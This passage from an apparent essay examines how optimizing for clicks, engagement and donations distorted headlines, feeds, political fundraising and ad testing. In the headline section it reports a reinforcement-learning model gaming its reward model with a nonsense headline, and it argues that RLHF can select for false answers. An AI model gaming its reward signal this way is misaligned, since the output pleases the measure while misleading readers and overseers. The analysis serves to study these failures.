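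A researcher could still use the archive to check whether choosing headlines by clicks makes them less accurate. Fact-checkers who didn't know the click rates would score every headline in a test for accuracy against the original story, where it still exists. About 60 tests would be enough to detect the correlation of −0.2 used in the earlier example.

The archive also contains 78,232 packages that never went into a proper test. Some are drafts that editors rejected, so comparing them with the tested headlines could show whether accuracy fell when editors cut the list from 25 to four. But neither comparison would detect accuracy lost when the drafts were written. Upworthy's staff wrote drafts to attract as many people as possible and didn't include a plain headline as a control, so nobody can say how accurate the headlines would have been if the staff hadn't been trying to win clicks.

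### Headlines written by machine

Developers can also train a language model to write headlines that do well. In an early attempt that went wrong, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a reward model for sensational headlines in *Clickbait?*. They used headlines with many comments from the Chinese site Tencent News as examples of sensational writing, and output from a summarization program as examples of dull writing. The reward model matched human judgements 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

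Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a headline-writing model to get high scores from a reward model. One of its headlines, in translation, was "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". It scored 0.99996 out of a possible 1. The headline-writing model had found a phrase that scored well but would not appeal to any reader.

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues mixed the reward with imitation of human headlines, and relied more on imitation when the human headline was already sensational. Human judges called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational. The judges also rated the headlines for fluency, but not for faithfulness to the articles.

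More recent work tries to attract readers without producing clickbait. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, leave the language model as it is and adjust its choice of each next word:

score of a word = log p + λ₁ · E − λ₂ · C

Here *p* is the probability the language model gives the word. *E* is one small model's estimate of how strongly the headline so far uses chosen techniques, such as arousing curiosity, and *C* is another small model's estimate of how likely the headline is to be clickbait. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much *E* and *C* count. When λ₂ is zero, the system favors engaging headlines without penalizing clickbait.

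Aperstein and colleagues conclude that clickbait appears when nothing penalizes it and isn't an inevitable result of optimizing for engagement. Their evidence is a handful of example rewrites. They haven't yet shown the headlines to human judges or measured real clicks.

The paper's own examples suggest that the penalty doesn't protect accuracy very well. One original headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the system turned this into a question about what was behind the Pentagon's investment but kept the figure. With the penalty, it produced "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the figure and hints at a scandal. In another case, the system with the penalty added "Behind Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets" to a headline about a government rift over encryption policy. Neither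 phrase was in the version produced without the penalty.

The clickbait model can't detect such changes because its input doesn't include the article. It was trained on Reuters headlines and exaggerated versions of them written by another language model, so it responds to style. A false headline in the style of Reuters would receive almost no penalty.

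## Replacing clicks with time spent and stated satisfaction

While Upworthy's editors were choosing headlines by clicks, YouTube and Facebook were using clicks to help decide which videos and posts people saw. Both companies came to think that clicks were a poor measure of what their users wanted, and both changed what they optimized for more than once, though each change fixed one problem and created another.

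### YouTube moves to watch time, then to surveys

In early 2012, YouTube suggested videos based on how many clicks they received. Its March 2012 notice, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compares this to recommending a TV show because many people flipped past it. From then on, time spent watching would count for more than clicks.

In a follow-up post, YouTube admitted that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and mentioned "cleavage thumbnails". The new system favored videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including whatever they watched next. Viewing time rose immediately, but YouTube later reported that views dropped by 20%. A company that judged changes by A/B testing their effect on views would have rejected the new system.

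Creators soon tried to exploit the new target. Some shortened their videos so more viewers would finish them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told them neither tactic would help.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it now counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't fill out the surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the available ratings to predict the missing ones. This model does much the same job as the reward model in RLHF.

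Viewers can be satisfied with videos that misinform them. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and Arab News reported concerns that ranking by satisfaction could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. YouTube's defence is that such videos satisfy very few viewers and get far fewer views on average than other videos. But a personalized system could learn to recommend flat-earth videos to the people who enjoy them, even if the videos do poorly on average.

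For news and information, YouTube stopped relying on viewers' opinions alone. Trained evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and medical doctors help with health claims. Another model applies these judgements to videos across the site, and its score can outweigh clicks, watch time and star ratings. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%. YouTube presumably counts these videos with the same model it uses to demote them. If so, the figure excludes any that the model misses.

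Quality and watch time don't always conflict. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

### Facebook tries to filter out clickbait

Facebook's ranking used to show posts to more people if they got a lot of clicks, which helped headlines that withheld information. In a survey described in *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook responded by also measuring whether people who clicked a link stayed away from Facebook for a while or came straight back, and how many people liked, shared or discussed the link compared with how many clicked on it.

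Two years later, Facebook's staff still saw publishers relying on clickbait and users complaining about it. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, say the earlier change helped, but not how much. This time Facebook labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait, based on whether they withheld necessary information or exaggerated the article. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" counted as exaggeration because apples are only bad for people who eat too many.

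Facebook then built a filter that learned which phrases were common in the labelled headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. It also demoted websites and Facebook pages that kept posting such headlines. The labels took account of what the article said, but the filter looked for typical phrases, so it could miss a false headline written in sober language. The clickbait penalty in Aperstein and colleagues' headline-writing system has the same weakness.

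### Points for comments and angry faces

In January 2018 Facebook made a much larger change to its ranking, which already used reactions, comments and shares. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the ranking would now favor posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions". It wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos, which its research suggested was bad for their well-being. It also had a business reason, since comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

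According to internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. It then adjusted the points based on how well the people knew each other.

Some of this worked. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. Time spent on the site fell, as Facebook had expected. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But in surveys that summer many users said their feeds had got worse, and Facebook's researchers found that misinformation was "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

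A post earned the same points for a fight as for a friendly conversation. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of the company's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every share and comment earned the full 30 points, together they were worth as much as 870,000 likes.

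Political parties noticed the change too, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had led them to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Parties and publishers had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, so their testimony isn't strong evidence. Better evidence came when Facebook scaled back the part of the formula that boosted posts people were likely to reshare or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests on political and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect, but Facebook checked for falsehood directly after changing the target, which none of the Upworthy studies did.

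Facebook made that change for political and health posts in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but wouldn't launch it if it caused a material loss of meaningful social interactions. By then Facebook was protecting the new proxy the way it might once have protected clicks.

Emoji reactions caused a similar problem. Before the launch, an employee asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would favor controversial posts, according to internal documents that lawyers for the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave Congress. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face, but the formula counted an angry face as a reason to show that person more posts like it.

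In 2019 Facebook's researchers found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political and health misinformation than on other political and health posts. They later found that the more "haha" reactions a political post had, the less its viewers trusted it. If viewers' trust is a reasonable guide to accuracy, the correlation *r* from the earlier formula was negative for this reaction. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and gave "haha", "wow" and "sad" one point each and "love" and "care" two. Employees commenting on the announcement discussed another trick, posts that promised a discount code to anyone who commented "Yes".

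### What Twitter users said they wanted

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it.

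The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, then shuffled the two sets together. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. They also said how partisan each political tweet was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

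| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

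Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. Yet participants barely preferred its choices overall, and they liked its political choices 0.18 standard deviations less than the most recent tweets. That difference is small, but an algorithm that gave people what they said they wanted should have chosen political tweets they liked more.

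Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones the algorithm had chosen. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Lambert describes a similar bias in people who rate chatbot answers.

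The fault may be fixable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally popular tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the problem. Twitter's algorithm had already picked half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

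Selecting content by considered judgement can therefore give different results from selecting by behavior, even from the same pool, so a result about clicks doesn't settle what optimizing for ratings would do to accuracy. Milli and colleagues didn't check whether the tweets were true, so their audit doesn't show which target is better for accuracy. The audit also tested only weak selection, since keeping the top half of a pool amounts to at most 0.69 nats, about the same as choosing the best of four headlines.

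The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row may have tired them. But *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 715 US users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. The researchers recruited users to match quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and asked them about values such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model then estimated which values each post expressed. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted.

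Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to object, and X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with posts leads the algorithm to show users more posts to argue with. That explanation is tentative, because only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions were replies.

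### Feeds built from stated preferences

Recent experiments have gone further by building feeds around what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote. The resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement-based feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds, which were further from the feed that maximized engagement than a random ordering would have been.

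The engagement feed in that experiment put less trustworthy posts at the top. The gap between the feeds necessarily narrowed further down because both drew on the same limited set of posts. Unlike Milli and colleagues' re-ranking, the young adults' own feeds didn't cut them off from the other side of politics, so a preference for one's own side may depend on what is available and how researchers ask about it.

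Asking users about their preferences in more detail doesn't necessarily produce a feed they like better. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on an interview with feeds based on preferences users wrote themselves. The interviews brought out extra preferences, which users approved, but users didn't prefer the resulting feeds. One user felt listened to with the simpler feed but not with the interview feed. The interviews had collected many preferences without establishing which mattered most, so minor ones could crowd out important ones. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their priorities.

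Companies also have commercial reasons to use stated preferences. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop of industry and academic experts, concludes that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding survey answers can keep even more of them. But platforms also use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that retain the most users, so even if survey answers help choose the posts, the company still decides whether to keep a new algorithm based on users' behavior.

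Meta says Facebook now asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what others will find worthwhile. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos and reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Meta figures cited by Social Media Today, the match between recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

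The survey behind that system has viewers rate, from one to five, how closely a video fits what they are interested in, as PPC Land reports in *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Someone fascinated by miracle cures could honestly give five points to a video about a cure that doesn't work.

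## Fundraising emails, false urgency and pre-checked donations

Political campaigns have less reason than YouTube or Facebook to care whether people are satisfied later. A campaign needs most of its money before election day, and it can quickly count what a fundraising email brings in. In November 2015, Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign used 50 different subject lines to ask supporters for money or invite them to enter contests, according to Michigan Public (2015). A specialist it quoted said campaigns look at how many people unsubscribe, but the most important number is how many do what the email asks. In Britain, a former Labour Party organizer quoted in The Week's *'Do not ignore'* said it was common to send up to four versions of an email with slightly different language or images.

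### Six ways to get an email opened

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur and colleagues, 2023) is a study of more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations sent during the 2020 US election cycle. The researchers checked the emails for six tactics that senders use to get people to open them. The Cyber Post gives examples from an earlier version of the study.

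| Tactic | What appears in the inbox |
|---|---|
| Withholding information | A vague subject line, such as "bumping this for you" |
| Sensationalism | "HUGE ANNOUNCEMENT" |
| Urgency | "1 huge goal, 1 last chance to help reach it!" |
| Obscured name | A sender's name that hides who wrote the email |
| Fake ongoing thread | A sender's name such as "John, me (2)", as if the recipient had already replied |
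| Fake reply or forward | "Re:" or "Fwd:" on an email that is neither |

The last three are dark patterns, meaning interfaces designed to make people do things they did not intend. For example, someone may open an email marked "Re:" because they think it answers something they wrote. The median active sender used dark patterns in 5% of its emails and the other three tactics, which create curiosity or pressure without directly deceiving anyone, in 37%. In the first 100,000 emails, the typical sender used at least one of the six tactics in about 43% of its emails, and 99% of senders used them at least occasionally.

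These figures count tactics, not false statements. A deadline in a subject line may be real, and "HUGE ANNOUNCEMENT" is too vague to fact-check. Claims in the body of the email are easier to check, and Mathur and colleagues warn of misleading promises there that someone will match each donation. MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds* describes other emails from the study that invited people to take a survey and then made it look as if they had to donate to submit their answers.

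The researchers collected emails at different locations in the US and found that senders were A/B testing their tactics, but this didn't establish how common the tactics would have been without testing. Measuring that would require a campaign's own records of every version it tried, how much each raised and whether its claims were true.

### How one checked box became two

The best-documented case comes from Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, which took online donations through WinRed, a for-profit company that serves Republican candidates. Shane Goldmacher of The New York Times traced it in an investigation that SBS republished as *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars*. It concerns pre-checked boxes, which commit donors to something unless they notice the box and uncheck it. The campaign changed its boxes in stages:

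1. In March 2020 a small yellow box appeared on the donation page with the words "Make this a monthly recurring donation". The text was bold and simple, but the box was already checked.
2. In June the campaign and the Republican National Committee tried out a second pre-checked box, which added an extra donation. Staff called it a "money bomb". An early test came just before Trump's birthday on June 14, and that day brought in more online donations than any before it. Both boxes then stayed for the rest of the campaign.
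3. In early September, after learning that Joe Biden's side had raised over $150 million more in August, the campaign changed the first box from monthly to weekly. Some people who meant to give once now gave six times in 30 days.
4. The campaign then took the words about weekly withdrawals out of bold and moved them below other text that was in bold. By October, donors sometimes had to read nine lines of bold text before reaching the weekly terms, and as many as eight more before reaching the terms of the extra donation.

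One donor, Stacy Blatt, was in hospice care and living on less than $1,000 a month when he gave $500 that September. In less than 30 days the campaign withdrew $3,000, and his rent and utility payments bounced.

Biden's donors mostly gave through ActBlue, a nonprofit that does the same job for Democrats. Before the money bomb, the two campaigns had almost identical refund rates.

| Share of online donations refunded in 2020 | Trump, on WinRed | Biden, on ActBlue |
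|---|---|---|
| Until Trump's birthday | 2.18% | 2.17% |
| After Trump's birthday | 12.29% | 2.24% |
| Whole year | 10.7% | 2.2% |

Trump's operation, including the party committees it shared accounts with, refunded $122.7 million. If its refund rate had stayed at 2.18%, it would have refunded about $25 million. Biden's refunds came to $21 million, according to Snopes' *Did the Trump Campaign Have To Issue Refunds for Recurring Donations?*.

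Biden's campaign is a rough control group, because anything that made donors in general want refunds should have raised both campaigns' refund rates. The pre-checked boxes may not explain the whole difference, since campaigns also refund people who exceed the legal limit, and Trump's campaign sent supporters an average of 15 emails a day in October and November. But bank staff who handled fraud claims saw complaints surge around the time the campaign switched to weekly withdrawals, and donors typically said they had intended to give only once or twice.

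The timing suggests that a clearly worded monthly box did much less harm than two boxes with weekly charges and the terms buried under other text. A pre-checked monthly box had been on the page since March, yet Trump's refund rate was no higher than Biden's until mid-June. Monthly charges had only had about three months to build up by then, so delay may explain part of the difference.

WinRed replied that donors had formally disputed only 0.87% of Trump donations with their credit card companies. It also said that ActBlue had pioneered pre-checked boxes, that the Democratic Party's congressional committees were still using them, and that campaigns choose their own settings. Trump made a similar defence: "We learned from liberal ActBlue — and now we're better than they are!" Snopes points out that neither WinRed nor Trump challenged the refund figures.

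The 0.87% figure understates how many people were unhappy, because WinRed usually granted refunds to avoid formal disputes, which cost it more than refunds did. The figure is also a share of transactions, while the refund rates are shares of money. WinRed was right that Democrats used the boxes too. ActBlue said it had begun phasing them out except for groups that explicitly asked for recurring donations, but it still allowed other groups to use them in spring 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *FEC wants prechecked 'recurring donations' banned after Trump use*. Biden's staff said they rarely used the boxes except on pages for people who had responded to a request for repeat donations. This may be why the same tool led to so few refunds on ActBlue.

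The boxes probably worked for the campaign. It kept nearly 90% of the money and could use much of the rest until after the election, which Goldmacher compares to an interest-free loan. WinRed also kept its fees on refunded donations, about $5 million before expenses. The campaign wanted money and measured exactly that, so this isn't an example of Goodhart's law, though the measure left out what the donors wanted.

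### What the rules allow now

In 2021 all six members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, voted to ask Congress to ban pre-checked boxes for recurring donations. The Hill's *FEC calls for ban on default recurring donation boxes* quotes their view that many contributors don't know the boxes are there. Under the proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Campaign Fundraising Tactic Enters Congressional Spotlight*, donors would have to actively agree to repeat payments. Campaigns would have to state the terms clearly, send a receipt, explain how to cancel and stop the payments as soon as a donor asked.

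The FEC can't impose this ban itself. It has held that recurring donations don't violate federal election law, and it has been unable to help people who complain about the boxes, according to *Rep. Mike Levin Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Combat Automatic Recurring Campaign Contributions* (Office of Rep. Mike Levin, 2025). In December 2024, the commission again included recurring donations among the 17 subjects on which it asked for new laws (FEC, 2024). Levin and three other members of Congress, two of them Republicans, reintroduced the Uncheck the Box Act in July 2025, when there was still no federal ban.

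In 2021 the attorneys general of Connecticut, Maryland, Minnesota and New York began investigating WinRed and ActBlue under state consumer protection laws. WinRed called the inquiry partisan because all four were Democrats who raised money through ActBlue. It went to court, arguing that only federal law applied, but lost in February 2023, when a federal appeals court ruled in *WinRed v Ellison* that Minnesota could investigate. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Minnesota Attorney General CID to Political Action Committee Not Preempted* quotes the court's objection that WinRed's argument would put even "'requesting' donations at gunpoint" beyond the reach of state law, because federal election law doesn't prohibit assault.

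That July a Connecticut judge ordered WinRed's technical services company to comply with the state's investigation, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Court Decision Requiring WinRed to Comply* (2023). Both rulings were about whether states could investigate, not whether the boxes were illegal.

All federal enforcement then stopped because the FEC needs four members to approve it and had only two during most of the 2026 midterm campaign. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 cases had piled up in 19 months, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was expected to confirm two new members on December 7, 2026. A working commission could deal with the backlog, but it could not ban pre-checked donation boxes without Congress.

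This leaves much of the job to the donation platforms. WinRed treats a monthly dispute rate above 1.79% as "excessive". *An Astounding Number of Kari Lake's Donors Want Their Money Back*, in The Intercept, found a rate of 14% in early 2025 for Lake, a Republican who had lost a Senate race in Arizona the previous November. Her campaign, which was still raising money to pay its debts, reported 568 chargebacks (payments reversed by a bank after a customer disputes them).

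Many of Lake's donors had repeatedly given the same small amount, a common sign of automatic payments. Some may have signed up willingly and forgotten to cancel after she lost, so the chargebacks don't prove that a pre-checked box misled them. ActBlue generally stops recurring donations a month after a candidate loses, which prevents many such disputes.

### Donors who give a hundred times

Political action committees (PACs) raise money to influence elections, and some Democratic-aligned ones do it through constant, frantic appeals. In *Hook and Squeeze* (data4democracy, 2026), the political scientist Adam Bonica combined records of more than 300 million donations with voter registration data to estimate donors' ages. He identified 145 Democratic-aligned "spam PACs", his term for PACs that rely on high-pressure messages and spend a large part of the proceeds on more fundraising.

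Around 138,000 people had each given to these PACs at least 100 times. Their average age was 75. They made up less than 1% of Democratic donors but supplied almost half of the $1.4 billion that the PACs had raised since 2017, an average of roughly $5,000 each. A 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility had donated more than 25,000 times, usually in small amounts, for a total of over $250,000.

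A sender can end up with donors like these without targeting anyone by age. Suppose a campaign sends a calm email to 100,000 people, and 500 of them give $20 each, for a total of $10,000. It sends a frantic email to another 100,000, and 100 of them give $15 ten times each, for a total of $15,000. A test that compares totals will choose the frantic email, even though far fewer people gave. The total doesn't show whether those 100 people could afford it or understood what they were doing.

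Lawyers for the Democratic Party's two congressional campaign committees told the Times that the committees don't target older people and don't have the data to do so. Lawyers for Mothership Strategies, one of the main fundraising firms, said that older Americans naturally give more because they are more politically engaged and have more money, and called Bonica's age estimates unreliable. Bonica replies that the median donor to candidates in 2020 was 59, far younger than the average frequent donor to spam PACs. He claims that older people are the ones who respond, not that anyone selected recipients by age.

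However, part of his result comes from how he defined spam PACs. He considered how many of a committee's donors were over 65 and how much it depended on people who gave extremely often, so the committees he chose were bound to have older and more frequent donors than others.

His figures for candidates don't rely on that classification, so they avoid some of this problem. About 20% of Democratic congressional candidates hired the same kind of fundraising firms. Those candidates together raised $570 million from the 138,000 frequent donors, compared with $37 million for the other 80%. Candidates who can afford such firms may be better known and raise more from everybody, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

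Much of the money pays for more fundraising. One network of PACs connected to the Progressive Turnout Project had raised more than $390 million from individuals by the end of 2025. Bonica estimates that 64 cents of every dollar went to fundraising and about 5 cents to candidates or ads supporting them. The group's lawyers put its fundraising costs at $177 million, or about 45 cents per dollar. Most of the disagreement is over $48 million of Facebook ads that the group classified as "digital organizing". Bonica counted them as fundraising because nearly all of them included a request for money.

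Bonica is a Democrat who wants his party to stop using these methods, and he published the investigation himself. The New York Times had edited and fact-checked it but decided not to run it, and he rejected The Bulwark's rewrite. Bonica says none of the groups that responded found an error in the underlying FEC records. He has made his data and code public, so other researchers can check his classifications.

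His earlier articles, from summer 2025, seem to have influenced ActBlue's rules. ActBlue contacted him about them and soon afterwards banned impersonating candidates and claiming unverified matching donations. Over the next four months, donations to spam PACs were 33% higher than in the same months of 2023. The new rules may still have limited the increase, since Democrats may have had more reason to give in 2025.

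### Do the tactics drive donors away?

Bonica argues that frantic appeals raise money now but reduce future donations. He calculates that Democratic campaigns spent 8 cents to raise a dollar in 2008 and more than 50 cents in 2024. Republicans adopted the tactics earlier, and they raised less from small and medium-sized donors in 2024 than in 2022, even though presidential years normally attract more interest.

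Both trends are consistent with people getting tired of the emails, but neither is strong evidence of it. Fundraising would also become more expensive if more campaigns were competing for the same donors, and enthusiasm for a party rises and falls for many reasons. The emails clearly hadn't driven away the most frequent donors, and even people who felt cheated sometimes stayed loyal. Ron Wilson, an 87-year-old who thought he had given Trump about $200, found that WinRed and Trump's committees had taken around $2,300 in more than 70 separate donations. He called WinRed predatory but told Goldmacher he was still completely loyal to Trump.

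A good experiment would randomly assign people to receive either frantic or plain appeals and then follow all their political donations for several years. A single campaign would struggle to run this experiment, because people in the plain group would still get frantic emails from other senders. MediaPost reports that in the first 100,000 emails of the Princeton study, 200 senders had shared people's addresses with others. At least 14 of them had said they didn't share personal information.

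Address sharing also weakens the incentive to hold back. If a donor gives up on political email after 50 campaigns have written to them, each campaign loses only a small part of what that donor would have given but keeps everything its own appeal brought in. A candidate whose campaign ends in November has even less reason to worry about whether people will donate two years later. Ordinary email tests count unsubscribes, but they can easily miss people who stay on the list and delete everything.

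A much shorter experiment could compare a false deadline with a real one, or an invented donation match with a genuine one, to measure how much money the lie itself raises. This can't be determined from refund rates or donation records.

### Testing and intent

An editor who tests four headlines may not know that the winner will mislead people, but someone who writes that every donation will be matched tenfold for the next hour usually knows whether that's true. Trump's campaign repeatedly promised matches that didn't exist and set false deadlines, according to Goldmacher. Testing can explain why a campaign kept using such claims, if they raised more money than honest versions did, but not why anyone wrote them.

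The Obama campaign's payment message won by confusing donors, but nothing in the published account suggests that staff planned this. Trump's campaign took the weekly donation terms out of bold and moved them below other text as complaints were rising, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for making them harder to notice.

Testing may still have encouraged the campaign to go further. The June trial produced a record day, which made a second box look worthwhile, and later versions built on it. But Goldmacher doesn't describe a test behind every change. The campaign switched to weekly withdrawals just after learning how far behind Biden it was, and it took the basic idea of a pre-checked box from other fundraisers. It could have ended up with much the same page without any A/B tests, because it was desperate and copying others.

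The case is therefore weak evidence that optimization discovers deception by itself, which the argument about AI training depends on. It's better evidence that measuring the money raised does nothing to remove deception once people have introduced it. In RLHF, no person has to introduce it, because the language model writes the candidate answers, and some will be false even if nobody intended to deceive.

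## Political ad testing and microtargeting: claims and measurements

A fundraising team can count the money an email brings in, but a campaign can't see how anyone votes after seeing a persuasive ad. It has to test the ad on something else, such as clicks or survey answers. Because no one could check the effect on individual votes, people could make large claims about political advertising, especially about microtargeting, which means using data about a person to choose which message they see.

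### The claims of 2016

The most famous claims concerned Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Republican campaigns in the US. According to *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical*, former employee Christopher Wylie told The Guardian in 2018 that the firm's system was a "psychological warfare" tool built for Steve Bannon, who ran Donald Trump's campaign in its last months. The Guardian's article described psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.

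Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, examined 31 of the group's servers and over 300,000 documents. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO 2020) describes how the system worked. Around 300,000 people used a personality-quiz app made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. Facebook let the app collect data on their friends as well, up to 87 million people in total. Kogan used quiz answers and Facebook likes to model personality traits, and his company supplied Cambridge Analytica with data on about 30 million US voters. The firm matched these people to voter files by name, date of birth and location. It then scored them on partisanship and other traits to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with ads.

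The firm used ordinary methods, mostly taking free, widely available machine learning software and trying different settings until the predictions improved. The ICO thought these predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data wasn't used to build the models. It also found that staff privately doubted their bosses' public claims.

The firm advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million adults, which the ICO said may have been an exaggeration. A partial list of the firm's datasets from September 2015 also suggests this. Someone who appeared in every dataset on individuals with a listed count would have had about 4,100 data points, only 10 of them from personality inventories.

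The ICO also found that the firm had no role in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. It suspected that campaigns had used Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't link the data to any particular ads. It didn't measure whether the ads changed votes, because that wasn't its job. Its findings are good evidence that the firm had no secret technique, but they don't show how well the ordinary techniques worked.

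Trump's campaign was also known for the number of ads it tried. An internal Facebook analysis, reported by Bloomberg in 2018, counted 5.9 million versions of its ads, compared with 66,000 for Hillary Clinton's campaign. Trump's campaign spent $44 million on Facebook over the same months, or about $7.50 per version. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, that pays for 750 views of each version and perhaps eight clicks. A campaign can find ads that attract clicks or donations by spending more on versions that do well early, but with so few views of each, it can't find out which of 5.9 million versions changes the most minds.

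### What the Swayable archive measured

The best evidence on testing ads for persuasion comes from Swayable, a company that runs survey experiments for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. It gave researchers the results for every video it tested during the 2018 and 2020 elections that was meant to help or hurt a candidate. Semafor puts the total at 146 experiments on 617 ads, with 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns couldn't withhold their failures or their most effective techniques. Four of the eight people who wrote the resulting article had a financial interest in Swayable, but the other four analysed the data independently and were free to publish whatever they found.

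Each experiment randomly assigned people to watch either one of a campaign's ads or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared each ad's average with the unrelated video's.

| Elections | Typical respondents per ad | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (points) |
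|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, offices below president | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the ads' effects after the researchers removed chance error. The article's text gave 1.5 points for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. All of these effects are small, but they vary widely relative to their average. Averaged across the elections and questions, the standard deviation was 51% of the mean effect, so ads about 50% more effective than average were common.

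Campaign staff and academics have many theories about which ads will persuade people most. The researchers had assistants code each video for features such as tone, messenger, emotion, production quality and whether it gave facts about policy, then checked whether any feature went with larger effects. Out of 39 comparisons across elections, only one was statistically significant in the same direction every time. "Pushy" ads made people like the candidate more, but had no consistent effect on vote choice, and the assistants barely agreed on which ads were pushy. Together, the main features explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, and in one set of elections they explained none.

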